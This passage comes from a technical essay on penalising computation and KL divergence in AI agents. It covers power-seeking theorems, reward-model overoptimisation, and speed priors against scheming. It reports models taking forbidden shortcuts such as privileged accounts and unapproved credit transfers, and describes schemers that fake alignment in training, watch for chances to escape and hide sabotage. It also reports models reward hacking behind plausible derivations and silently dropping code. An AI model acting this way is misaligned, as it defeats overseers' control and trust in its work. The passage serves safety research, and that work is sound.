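The limit is also easy to measure wrongly. Suppose the technician is equally likely to answer yes or no, and gives one of four equally likely reasons for a no. The robot's uncertainty about the full reply is 2 bits. The robot then runs a computation that makes it 90% sure of a no but gives it no information about the reason. Its uncertainty about the full reply rises to about 2.27 bits, although it can now predict the decision far better. An overseer that checked only total uncertainty after this result would approve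 the computation. Averaging over all the computation's possible results would expose the problem, but would require good estimates of results that never occurred.

The overseer's decisions also leak information. When the overseer blocks a computation, the robot learns that the computation reveals something about the technician. Results that are harmless individually can reveal more when the robot combines them or studies them for longer. An approved computation might also contain a capable agent, which could look for flaws in the overseer and disguise what it is doing.

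A robot that can't predict people could still gain power over them. For example, it could lock the technician out of the control room without modeling the technician's mind. And because the overseer keeps the robot from better plans, the robot has a reason to disable the overseer.

### Objections to counting goals

This matters only if capable agents tend to seek power, and critics doubt that the theorems show that they do. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes claims that are easily confused. Something can be useful for most goals even if most agents don't pursue it, and agents can pursue it without going so far as to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but concern for other people and the law keeps Thorstad from robbing banks. The Pac-Man argument concerns staying alive and keeping options open, which are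 far less extreme than world domination.

A more technical objection is that an agent acts on the goal it has, not on rearrangements of that goal. If death is worth 10 to Pac-Man and the fruits are worth less, Pac-Man walks into the ghost, even though four other orderings of the same rewards would have led it to survive. The number of such orderings matters only if training could easily have produced one of those other goals, and Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorems need to argue that it could. Designers choose rewards deliberately, and a person deciding whether to help an old lady is unlikely to harm her just because there are more ways to harm than to help.

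Thorstad also asks what would happen if shutdown led to "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then adding a Dreamland would be a simple way to stop agents from avoiding shutdown. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would see the Dreamland states as much the same. In that case, counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour, including whether agents will avoid shutdown.

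The Pac-Man calculation has the same weakness. If the game had eight death screens and two fruits, an agent following a uniform default over outcomes would survive one time in five instead of two times in three, though nothing important about the game would have changed. For an agent with an information cost, however, the default is part of the design and directly affects behaviour. A designer who gives shutdown most of the default probability gets some of Dreamland's benefit without fooling the agent, at least while the stakes are small relative to λ.

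*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* offers a partial reply to the critics. Its theorems assume that the agent maximises expected utility, but almost nothing about its final goals. The paper also notes that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. But it also shows why not knowing an agent's goals limits what anyone can predict. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome's probability to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the others. An agent that likes three of the outcomes equally and dislikes the fourth prefers the first option, which guarantees an outcome it likes. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a one-half chance of that outcome instead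 of one-third. No ranking of the two options by power would therefore predict both choices.

Turner's dissertation predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world, and estimated a roughly 70% chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years. Turner later came to think that the focus on optimal policies had been misguided. On this later view, the theorems are still informative about the goals an agent represents internally when it plans, but not about the rewards people use to train it. Turner and Tadepalli had already noted in 2022 that a reward shapes a network during training but does not necessarily become the network's goal. A network might learn rules of conduct from its rewards instead of long-term goals.

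The theorems therefore apply better to some agents than to others. A grid-world planner takes its reward as its goal and calculates the consequences of every action, so the counting argument applies well to it. Whether a trained language model has goals of this kind is an empirical question. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) sensibly argues that the critiques don't eliminate the safety concern but do change what the evidence has to establish.

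Turner and Tadepalli also explain why weak agents may seem safer than they are. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, an early learning algorithm called DQN explored too poorly to leave the first room, whatever the reward, so it couldn't seek power. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explored well enough to solve the game and would probably leave the room for most rewards. A high enough information cost could limit a capable agent in the same way DQN was limited, but it would do so by removing the agent's ability to carry out complicated plans, including the ones people want.

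### When agents take resources they may not use

Tests that resemble real deployments give some idea of when agents break rules to get resources. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten language models seven realistic tasks at a computer terminal. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually prohibited. In one, the model had to submit a GPU training job before a deadline and could do so through a higher-privilege account it wasn't supposed to use. In another, it could cover a budget shortfall by moving credits from another team without approval. The experimenters scored what the models did to the system, not what they wrote about their intentions.

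The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. This count includes some versions of the jobs in which the rules permitted the shortcut. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of the cases. Telling a model that success was critical made little difference. Blocking the official procedure, so that only the shortcut could complete the job, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points.

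Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues didn't vary the cost of thinking. Three of the seven jobs also produced 85% of the cases, so the average is a poor guide to how often a model would take computing capacity specifically. They caution that the behaviour need not reflect strategic planning against people. Still, the blocked procedure resembles setting a computing budget too low for the task, because the agent must then fail or find more capacity elsewhere. A tight budget is less likely to have this effect if the agent can report that the task doesn't fit, or ask for more capacity and sometimes get it.

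## What the cost protects against when the reward is wrong

The language models that took prohibited shortcuts broke written rules, but an agent can also do harm while pursuing exactly the reward it was given, because that reward is only an estimate of what people want. For a language model, the estimate often comes from a *reward model*, a second network that learns from people's ratings to score answers nobody has rated. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train the language model to raise this score and penalize it for KL divergence from the model they started with, which serves as its default policy. They hope that staying near the default will help the model avoid answers whose scores are badly wrong.

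### An imagined adversary

Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, proved that maximising reward minus a KL charge is equivalent to playing a game. The agent picks its policy, and an imaginary adversary then lowers the rewards to do as much damage as possible, at a penalty that grows exponentially with each reduction. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, restate the penalty as a limit and extend the result to sequences of decisions. Let Δ(a) be the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward for action a, with a negative value for an increase. The adversary can choose any changes that satisfy

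$$\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\lambda}\;\le\;1.$$

In words, the average of exp(reduction/λ) under the default policy can be at most 1.

The adversary's most damaging choice against a policy π is Δ(a) = λ ln[π(a)/π0(a)]. This meets the limit exactly, because each term of the sum becomes π(a) and these add up to 1. Its average under π is λ times the KL divergence, which is the agent's charge, so the charge equals the most this adversary could take away. If the true rewards differ from the measured ones by amounts within the limit, the agent still earns at least its measured reward minus the charge.

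Suppose λ is 1 and the hospital robot can deliver a blood sample by the lift, by a ramp or through a service tunnel it rarely uses.

| Route | Default probability | Measured reward | Chosen probability | Worst-case reduction | Reward afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 60% | 0 | 27% | −0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ramp | 39% | 1 | 48% | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Tunnel | 1% | 4 | 25% | 3.21 | 0.79 |

The robot's average measured reward is 1.47 and its charge is 0.68, which leaves 0.79. After the adversary's changes, all three routes are worth the same. Ortega and Lee show that this always happens at the optimum, and interpret the agent's randomness as hedging. If the robot always took the tunnel, the adversary could lower the tunnel's reward by 4.6 and leave the robot with −0.6.

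No term in the sum can exceed 1, so the reduction for an action is at most λ ln(1/π0(a)). This limit is 4.6 for the tunnel, 0.94 for the ramp and 0.51 for the lift. For an action that the default takes nine times in ten, it would be 0.11. The cost therefore gives less protection against errors in the reward the more often the default already takes the action. If the robot's default route goes through the ward of sleeping patients, the cost will barely discourage that route when the reward ignores them.

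The limit also forces the adversary to offset reductions in some rewards with increases in others. In a grid world where Brekelmans and colleagues gave an agent 5 for reaching a goal and −1 for stepping in water, the adversary lowered the reward for the last step to the goal and raised it for steps towards the water. Real errors need not balance. The robot's designer might overestimate the tunnel's reward while scoring the lift and the ramp correctly. The guarantee then weakens by λ times the logarithm of the sum. If the overestimate is no larger than λ ln(1/π0), the guarantee weakens by less than 0.7λ. Beyond that point, it weakens by almost as much as the overestimate grows. If the tunnel's true reward is −96 instead of 4, the robot still takes it on a quarter of its trips and averages about −23.

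This protection depends on what the default rarely does, and that may have little to do with which rewards are doubtful. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes a different adversary, which distorts the agent's beliefs about the reward and incurs a KL penalty for doing so. When the penalty's coefficient is 1, an answer that is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0 counts as only 0.69, while an answer that is certainly worth 5 still counts as 5. According to the paper, this coefficient and the one on the penalty for leaving the default serve different purposes and needn't be equal. This approach lets a designer directly use knowledge of where the reward is unreliable, which a KL penalty on behaviour doesn't allow.

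### A tiny probability of an enormous score

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for some errors in the reward, a KL penalty gives no protection, however heavily it is weighted. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They write the measured reward as true utility plus an error, and ask how often the default policy produces very large errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

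Suppose the measured reward under the default policy has a heavy tail, exceeding x with probability 1/x³ for x above 1. A new policy raises the total probability of outcomes above a high threshold, without changing the relative probabilities of outcomes on either side of it. The table compares this with a light tail, where the probability of exceeding x is e⁻ˣ.

| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | Added reward, heavy tail | KL in nats, heavy tail | Added reward, light tail | KL in nats, light tail |
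|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 150 | 0.22 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,500 | 0.034 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01% | 15,000 | 0.0045 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

If the measured reward has a heavy tail, a policy can increase it without limit while the KL divergence from the original policy shrinks towards zero. The divergence is roughly the new policy's probability of outcomes above a high reward threshold, times the logarithm of how much that probability has increased. Under a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than the threshold, so the policy can gain more reward even as it chooses extreme outcomes less often. Under a light tail, each extra unit of reward adds about one nat of divergence, so any fixed limit on the KL divergence also limits the measured reward.

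This is consistent with the duality result because a heavy-tailed overestimate never fits within the adversary's limit. The average of exp(error/λ) under the default is infinite for every λ when errors are heavy-tailed, but finite for large enough λ when they are light-tailed. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the guarantee weakens by σ²/(2λ).

In the heavy-tailed case, the policy barely changes, so true utility stays close to its default level, provided it is light-tailed. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation achieves nothing, not that it causes damage. But if true utility has a heavy *lower* tail, the same construction produces a policy with a tiny information-processing cost and an arbitrarily large true loss.

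Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper bound, lowering λ towards zero raises true utility without limit. For example, if both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, a policy trained at λ = 0.5 gains 4 in measured reward, of which 2 is true utility. With errors three times as large, true utility still rises by 2, but that is only a tenth of the measured gain.

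Independence between error and utility is a strong assumption. Suppose a reward model makes errors only on middling answers. The highest scores then go to middling answers with positive errors, and utility stops improving however hard the agent optimises. A commenter on the forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* argued that without independence we can predict effectively nothing about the outcome, and questioned why error should have a heavier tail than utility. The theorem proves that bad policies with a low KL penalty exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence will both grow.

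### How heavy are the tails in practice?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger one to score another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for sequences that the larger model would greatly overrate. A policy that produced the most useful of these 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by about 13 nats and raise average reward by only about 0.02. But there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so the search could easily have missed sequences that the model overrates far more.

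Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also report that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They made the tails heavier by raising scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs, which preserves the ranking of answers. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these scores with a KL penalty and evaluated it with a stronger reward model not used in training. As the trained model moved away from its default, the training scores generally kept rising, but the stronger reward model's scores rose and then collapsed.

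In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues left the scores unaltered and trained a model to attack a reward model by searching for token sequences that score highly, whether or not they make sense. With a KL penalty, the distribution of scores developed a heavier upper tail, and the score from a separate reward model again rose and then fell. So light tails on ordinary text don't guarantee light tails once an agent searches for the reward model's mistakes.

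Zhang and colleagues had more success with a penalty on Rényi divergence, the generalisation of KL that Csaba used to model information costs. At orders above 1, it penalises large increases in an outcome's probability more heavily than KL does. For the three heavy-tailed policies in the table above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 18, 28 and 37 nats, so it rises across the policies while KL falls. In both experiments, the score from the outside judges rose and levelled off instead of collapsing. Part of this benefit may come from the penalty being larger overall rather than better targeted, because the experiments used the same penalty coefficient throughout and Rényi divergences of order above 1 are never smaller than KL. The outside judges were also reward models, so they may share some mistakes with the ones they were checking.

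Hsu, Lei and Chen (*Best-of-Tails*, 2026) estimated the tail of the score distribution separately for each of 500 prompts and found tails ranging from light to heavy. But their scores have a fixed maximum, and they call a tail heavy when many answers score close to that maximum. Their results are a reason to adjust the charge from prompt to prompt, though they don't show that reward models make the unbounded errors in Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

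A bounded reward rules out the failure that theorem describes, but clipping the reward to bound it can introduce another error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would have no incentive to consider huge gains or losses if its designer clipped its profits.

Bounded errors can also ruin a policy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a default that gives three answers with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward is 0.6 times acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious score, which gives the rare, worst answer the highest reward. Suppose the spurious score is 1 for that answer and 0 for the others. At λ = 0.1, average acceptability rises from 0.74 to 0.82, because the model mostly shifts from the second answer to the first. At λ = 0.02, it drops to 0.47,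 because the model gives the worst answer 86% of the time.

A high enough KL penalty works well when the reward is wrong. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds the same pattern for a range of reward errors. When the reward is inaccurate for the best answers, performance can look acceptable at a small divergence and then collapse as the divergence grows. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a more general version. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises a reward will cause a catastrophe unless the reward contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. But if a KL penalty constrains the agent tightly enough, even a little information can define a reward that improves on the default.

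A KL penalty at least partly substitutes for a more careful reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares an ordinary reward model with one trained to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. Policies trained with the ordinary model did much better with a KL penalty than without it, while those trained with the pessimistic model did better without the penalty.

### When the default only imitates someone trustworthy

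So far we have assumed that the default is safe to fall back on. In practice, a language model's default is usually a network trained to predict human text, which only approximates how a trusted person would behave. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a capable agent can exploit the difference.

Suppose the hospital's porters never open the medicine store, but an imitation of them, trained on limited data, opens it with a probability of one in a thousand. A robot that also opens the store one time in a thousand has zero divergence from the imitation but infinite divergence from the porters. A robot that always opens it diverges from the imitation by 6.9 nats. The duality's protection of λ ln(1/π0) also depends on the imitation's probabilities, not the porters'.

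The problem is worst in new situations. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates and gives shorter hypotheses more weight. Each hypothesis has a slightly longer variant in which the porters behave the same way until some event happens for the first time, such as every lift failing at once, and maximise the robot's reward from then on. Both hypotheses make identical predictions until the event, so no amount of earlier data can separate them. The imitator can only give the variant less weight for its length, halving the weight for each extra bit. If the addition takes 30 bits to describe, the robot can maximise its reward after the event for a total penalty of at most 21 nats, however long it runs. As with a single power-gaining act, the robot incurs the penalty once and keeps the benefit.

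More training data barely helps. Some simple events that had never happened before will occur in the added data, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that still hasn't happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

One experiment tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded to a sentiment classifier. Mixtral played the student and also served as the agent's default. The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

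With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used much of its 20 nats on the first few silences. Mixtral itself then predicted more silence because it continued the pattern, so the agent could stay silent using few additional nats. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. In comparisons of pairs of transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose plain Mixtral over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

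A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the default does in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed close to the model of human text but moved far from real human text. Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as high a proportion of silences, so a low average divergence per token is not reassuring.

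The experiment covers one odd task and a handful of training runs, and the resulting behavior was rude rather than dangerous. It shows that an agent can use a small budget to push a language model into a simple, inhuman pattern, but not that an agent would wait for an unprecedented event and then exploit it, which Cohen and colleagues say present systems were too weak to do. Their theorem also concerns an imitator that nobody could build. However, the reward for each reply was between 0 and 1, so the failure didn't depend on heavy tails.

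Replacing KL divergence with another measure of distance could weaken the protection. Total variation, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. A limit of 0.01 on total variation would let an agent take, with 1% probability, an action that its default policy never takes. A KL penalty would be infinite if the agent gave that action any positive probability.

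Cohen and colleagues propose changing the default instead. Their pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one model has a porter turning left 90% of the time and right 10%, and another has the porter turning each way half the time, the imitator turns left with probability 0.5 and right with probability 0.1. It asks for help the remaining 40% of the time. If the true model is in the set, an agent that stays within a KL budget of the imitator also stays within that budget of the real person. The imitator then gives zero probability to any action the person would never take, so no reward can lead an agent within the budget to take it. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and an agent that stays close to the imitator may lose some of the benefits of superhuman ability.

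A KL penalty is therefore most useful against moderate overestimates of unusual actions, when the default is sound. Raising λ helps in only some of the other cases. If the reward is wrong about a habit, a higher λ pulls the agent further towards that habit, and no finite λ brings a heavy-tailed error within the adversary's limit. A higher λ helps when the default is a poor imitation, but it does this by keeping the agent close to ordinary behaviour everywhere, including where people would welcome a better plan.

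## Penalising computation during training: less scheming or more shortcuts

A KL penalty depends on what an agent does, so it has no effect on an agent that behaves just as a trusted person would, but for different reasons. Suppose the hospital robot wants to control every charging point and knows that its developers would retrain it if they knew. During training, it makes its deliveries as well as an honest robot would. It starts hoarding charging points only once nobody can retrain it. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls this *scheming*, which means pretending to be aligned with the developers' goals during training to gain power later. Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 25% that standard training would produce a schemer if the model were goal-directed, somewhat more capable than people and aware of how its developers were training it.

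The two robots make the same deliveries, but the schemer has more to think about. With a penalty on computation, the honest robot should score slightly higher, so training should favour it. But the same penalty would also favour a robot that skips part of the job and records it as done.

### The extra reasoning that scheming takes

A schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its long-term goal, which an honest model never needs to consider. It also has to check whether the time has come to escape or take over, and to tell real opportunities from traps. If it sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, for example by hiding flaws in the code it writes, it has to plan the sabotage and keep its cover story consistent. Carlsmith thinks the first of these tasks is probably easy, checking for opportunities is harder when people monitor the model closely, and sabotage is harder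 still. Spending too much thought on checking makes the model do worse at its task, which training penalises, but waiting too long may help people close off its opportunities.

Carlsmith estimates how much computation the initial decision alone takes. A network with 1,000 layers might perform up to 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If the decision takes ten of those steps, and the model doesn't start on its task until it has decided, scheming uses about 0.1% of the computation that could have gone into the task.

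Training tends to favour simple solutions, which may give scheming an advantage too. Almost any long-term goal would give a model a reason to do well in training, so a schemer's goal can be very simple, while an honest model's goal has to match what training rewards. Carlsmith guesses that specifying the more complicated goal takes at most a millionth of a large model's parameters.

On these figures, the extra computation is 1,000 times as large as the saving in parameters. But this comparison is decisive only if training is about as sensitive to a given percentage of computation as to the same percentage of parameters, and there is no particular reason to think it is. Carlsmith concludes that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal, but calls the calculation hazy. Both effects could easily be too small to matter compared with ordinary choices,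 such as when to stop training.

### The case for a speed prior, and against it

A *speed prior* is a preference, built into training, for solutions that run quickly. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* treats training as a search over programs and compares an honest program with two kinds of schemer. To illustrate the comparison with invented numbers, suppose that training minimises a program's length in bits plus c times the number of steps it runs, and that the programs differ only in the following ways.

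| Program | Bits for goals and checks | Extra steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: stores a goal that fits the training tasks | 200 | 0 |
| Slow schemer: stores a very simple goal and works out the rest each time | 20 | 1,000 |
| Fast schemer: stores both goals and a test of whether training is over | 250 | 10 |

The fast schemer loses to the honest program at any value of c, because it is longer and slower. The slow schemer is 180 bits shorter than the honest program, so it wins if c is below 0.18 bits per step and loses if c is higher. The post argues that realistic values of c probably favour the honest program. A program that rediscovers a fact by searching has to check wrong candidates as well as the right one, so storing a useful fact should usually add less to the combined penalty for length and computation. The post presents this as an intuition that still needs testing. The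 honest program is honest only in a limited sense, since its goal may fit the training tasks but be wrong elsewhere.

Developers could apply a speed prior by giving a model very little computation per action at first and adding more only until it performs well. A schemer has to solve the same task as the honest program and also think about its own situation, so the honest program should succeed first. The increases would have to be small enough that some level is sufficient for the honest program but not for the schemer, and training the model again at each level would be expensive.

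This argument is weakest when a schemer can reuse its conclusions. If the slow schemer has a memory that lasts for 1,000 episodes, it can work everything out once, which takes an average of one step per episode instead of 1,000. The honest program then wins only if c is above 180 bits per step. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* therefore recommends against giving models memory across episodes, a restriction that would rule out many useful agents.

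Training could also store the conclusion "do well in training" in the network's weights. Carlsmith points out that training might then keep this rule and discard the goal behind it, leaving a model that does well in training and has no plan to take power. Whether there is an opportunity to take power is harder to store because the answer changes. However, a model that waits for an unmistakable opportunity may need to check only rarely.

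A penalty on every step of computation applies to all tasks, whereas a cap on running time leaves a schemer with spare time on every easy task. Neither does much about a schemer that appears early in training. A model might acquire a bad goal before it understands that it is in training, and then protect that goal by behaving well. The comparison of programs shows which one training would favour, but training may not turn one into another.

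*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* quotes an objection from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who doubts that developers could use a strong speed prior without losing too much performance. Networks only just large enough to fit their training data often do unusually badly on new data, and larger networks do better. If size is a good measure of speed, choosing the fastest network that fits the training data would mean choosing one that does badly on new data. But size is an imperfect measure, because a wide network with few layers can have many parameters and still take few sequential steps.

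The fastest program for a varied set of tasks may itself search for other programs, and this inner search need not favour speed. If it selects the simplest program that works, programs with very simple goals regain their advantage.

### How a length penalty works

Developers mostly penalise a language model's written reasoning, and they do it to save money. Under an ordinary reward, as *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) notes, a correct answer earns the same whether it takes 50 tokens or 2,000. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, have the model answer each problem several times and reward each answer with

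$$R=\text{accuracy}\times\bigl(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)\bigr),\qquad z=\frac{\text{length}-\text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean and standard deviation are those of the lengths of correct answers to the same problem, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. α sets the strength of the penalty. At α = 0.4, a correct answer of average length receives a reward of 0.8, and one that is a standard deviation shorter receives 0.89. A wrong answer of any length receives 0, so giving up quickly isn't rewarded. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) surveys many variants, including one that adjusts the penalty to the model's current accuracy.

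Before training with the penalty, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote more than a page to work out 1 + 1. After training with α at 0.2, it used 83% fewer tokens on school-level word problems. On competition problems, it used 27% fewer and lost 4% in accuracy. The penalty therefore removed more reasoning from the easier problems, where the model needed it less.

But α doesn't always control how strong the penalty is. Many training methods divide the rewards for a group of answers by the spread of those rewards. If every answer in the group is correct, the rewards differ only because of length, and the division magnifies those differences to the same size whatever α is. When Arora and Zanette included this step, answers shortened rapidly and accuracy fell sharply.

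Even a fairly strong length penalty puts little pressure on a model to stop scheming. Suppose that correct answers average 4,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,000, and that the model uses 20 of those tokens for scheming. At α = 0.4, omitting those 20 tokens would raise the reward by 0.002, while ordinary variation in length changes the reward by about 0.08 from one answer to the next. A habit that made one more answer in 400 correct would raise the average reward by as much as omitting the scheming.

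If every answer contains the same 20 tokens of scheming, even this small pressure disappears, because the mean includes them too. Training can remove the scheming only if the model sometimes leaves it out.

*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* makes a similar forecast about DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose training put no pressure on its reasoning to look harmless. If the model had started out with scheming in its reasoning, the post gives a 75% chance that the same amount of training, with a mild length penalty, would not have removed it. The reason given is that training tolerates a lot of waste and explores alternatives poorly.

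The post nevertheless gives other reasons for optimism. DeepSeek's models have extensive knowledge of AI training and can reason long enough to consider a takeover, yet their reasoning shows no scheming in ordinary training environments. One explanation is that they learned to reason mostly from human text, in which people rarely solve maths problems as part of a plot. Another is that the same weights produce both short and long reasoning, so a model that behaves well when it has no room to plan will probably also behave well when it does. A commenter objected that an OpenAI model had reasoned at length about how its developers would score it. The author replied that those examples came from tests whose prompts pointed towards such behaviour.

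### Cheating is often the quickest way to a reward

*Reward hacking* means exploiting a flaw in the reward to score well without doing the intended task. A length penalty can make it much more attractive. Suppose a model can either solve a problem properly, which always gives the right answer, or use a trick that takes almost no tokens. If the grader detects the trick, the model earns nothing. Without a length penalty, proper solutions earn 1, so the trick is worse if there is any chance of detection. At α = 0.4, proper solutions earn about 0.8 on average and an undetected trick earns nearly 1. As long as tricks are rare, they earn more on average than proper solutions if the grader detects fewer than 20% of them. An undetected trick earns about 0.2 more than a proper solution, which is 100 times as much as a schemer would gain by leaving out its 20 tokens.

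Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, used the same idea to detect reward hacking, reasoning that models exploit a loophole when it takes less effort than the task. They trained models on maths problems with the answer disguised as a problem number, and on others where the grader accepted any negative number. The models learned to use these loopholes while still writing plausible derivations. One model ended its working with a deliberate-looking "correction" that gave the leaked answer.

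To detect this, Wang and colleagues cut the reasoning off at various points, forced the model to answer, and measured the average reward each time. A model that has copied the answer can earn the reward almost from the start, while one that is solving the problem needs most of its reasoning. In one maths test, this method reached an F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, of nearly 1, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter model that read the full reasoning. On programming tasks, the method scored 0.6, compared with less than 0.1 for a 32-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning.

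Using the method requires knowing the reward, including any flaws in it. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) removes this requirement by comparing each early answer with the model's own final answer. It separated honest reasoning from reasoning with a leaked answer on 50 pairs of school-level problems, although the prompts supplied the leaked answers and no model had learned to cheat in training.

These experiments show that cheating takes less reasoning, but they didn't test whether a length penalty causes more cheating. The length of the written reasoning didn't reveal which models were cheating, because those models kept writing derivations they no longer needed. The results suggest that a length penalty would encourage them to stop. That might expose the cheating, since an answer to a hard problem with no working looks suspicious, but it would also leave no reasoning to cut short. In one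 of Wang and colleagues' programming tests, the smallest model dropped its reasoning altogether, so they had to leave it out of the comparison.

### Habits that save effort

Cutting corners may also affect how a model responds to harmful requests. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, identified three "effort-minimizing" habits in models' reasoning: looking for confirmation of a first guess, relying on familiar options, and following only part of the instructions. They had a language model edit worked solutions to school-level maths problems into two versions of similar length, one with these habits added and one with them removed. They then trained eight models on each version and measured how often the models gave harmful answers to harmful requests. The table gives the change in percentage points.

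| Model | Habits removed | Habits added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −5.7 | +22.2 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | −6.8 | +21.3 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.3 | +7.7 |
| OLMo2-1B | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −2.1 | +21.1 |
| Phi3.5-MoE | −0.7 | +5.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +29.2 | +36.0 |
| OLMoE-7x1B | −0.7 | +4.6 |

The average increase was about 15 points with the habits and 2 without them, although the maths solutions contained nothing harmful. The effect varied widely between models. OLMo2-1B hardly changed, while Mixtral became much worse with or without the habits. Length was similar throughout, so Yan and colleagues conclude that it isn't the main cause. The Qwen3 models they tested gave fewer harmful answers with their written reasoning switched off. Developers should therefore worry about a length penalty mainly if it trains a model to reason carelessly, rather than just to write less.

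In 2026, two researchers looked for such side effects by training Qwen3-4B on maths problems for 100 steps, using Arora and Zanette's reward formula with α at 0.4. The model's accuracy on a recent mathematics competition held up. The researchers then gave the original and trained models a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelling, "independant", and asked them to count the spelling errors. The original model was right 94% of the time, because it went through the text word by word. The trained model was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had checked the text a paragraph at a time and found no errors.

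With 100 attempts by each model, a gap of ten points could still be partly due to chance. But in the failed attempts, the penalised model chose the quicker method at the start of its reasoning, before it had written much that it could shorten, so the penalty had changed its strategy as well as its wording. When the researchers told the model to work step by step, it went back to checking every word. It could still do the task carefully, but the penalty had made it less likely to do so without being told.

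A more heavily penalised version of the model failed more subtly on a coding test. The researchers asked it to move one function out of a class and return the complete, working code. It moved the function correctly, but often left out all the code that had followed it in the class, none of which needed changing. When the researchers reordered the class so that a later part did need a change, the model's performance recovered completely.

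The researchers consider this mild laziness because the model still did the essential work, but a user who replaced the old file with the new one would lose part of the program. A language model that read the reasoning couldn't predict when this would happen, because the trained model never mentioned that it would leave code out.

Other changes were smaller. The researchers gave three penalised models 2,500 requests for help with fraud and deception. All three gave more terse refusals and fewer explained ones, but overall compliance barely changed, and in no consistent direction. On 100 ordinary conversations, a judge found no clear change in invented facts, confusion or rudeness. So this length penalty made the model careless in particular ways, without the broad increase in harmful answers that Yan and colleagues produced by teaching careless habits directly. The penalty rewarded brevity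 only on correct maths answers, which may have limited the damage.

### Does shorter reasoning hide more?

Reasoning is *faithful* if it reveals what led to the answer. The usual test is to add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B, and check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint when it switches to the hinted answer. Arora and Zanette reported that a length penalty made reasoning less faithful. The researchers who trained Qwen3-4B found the opposite.

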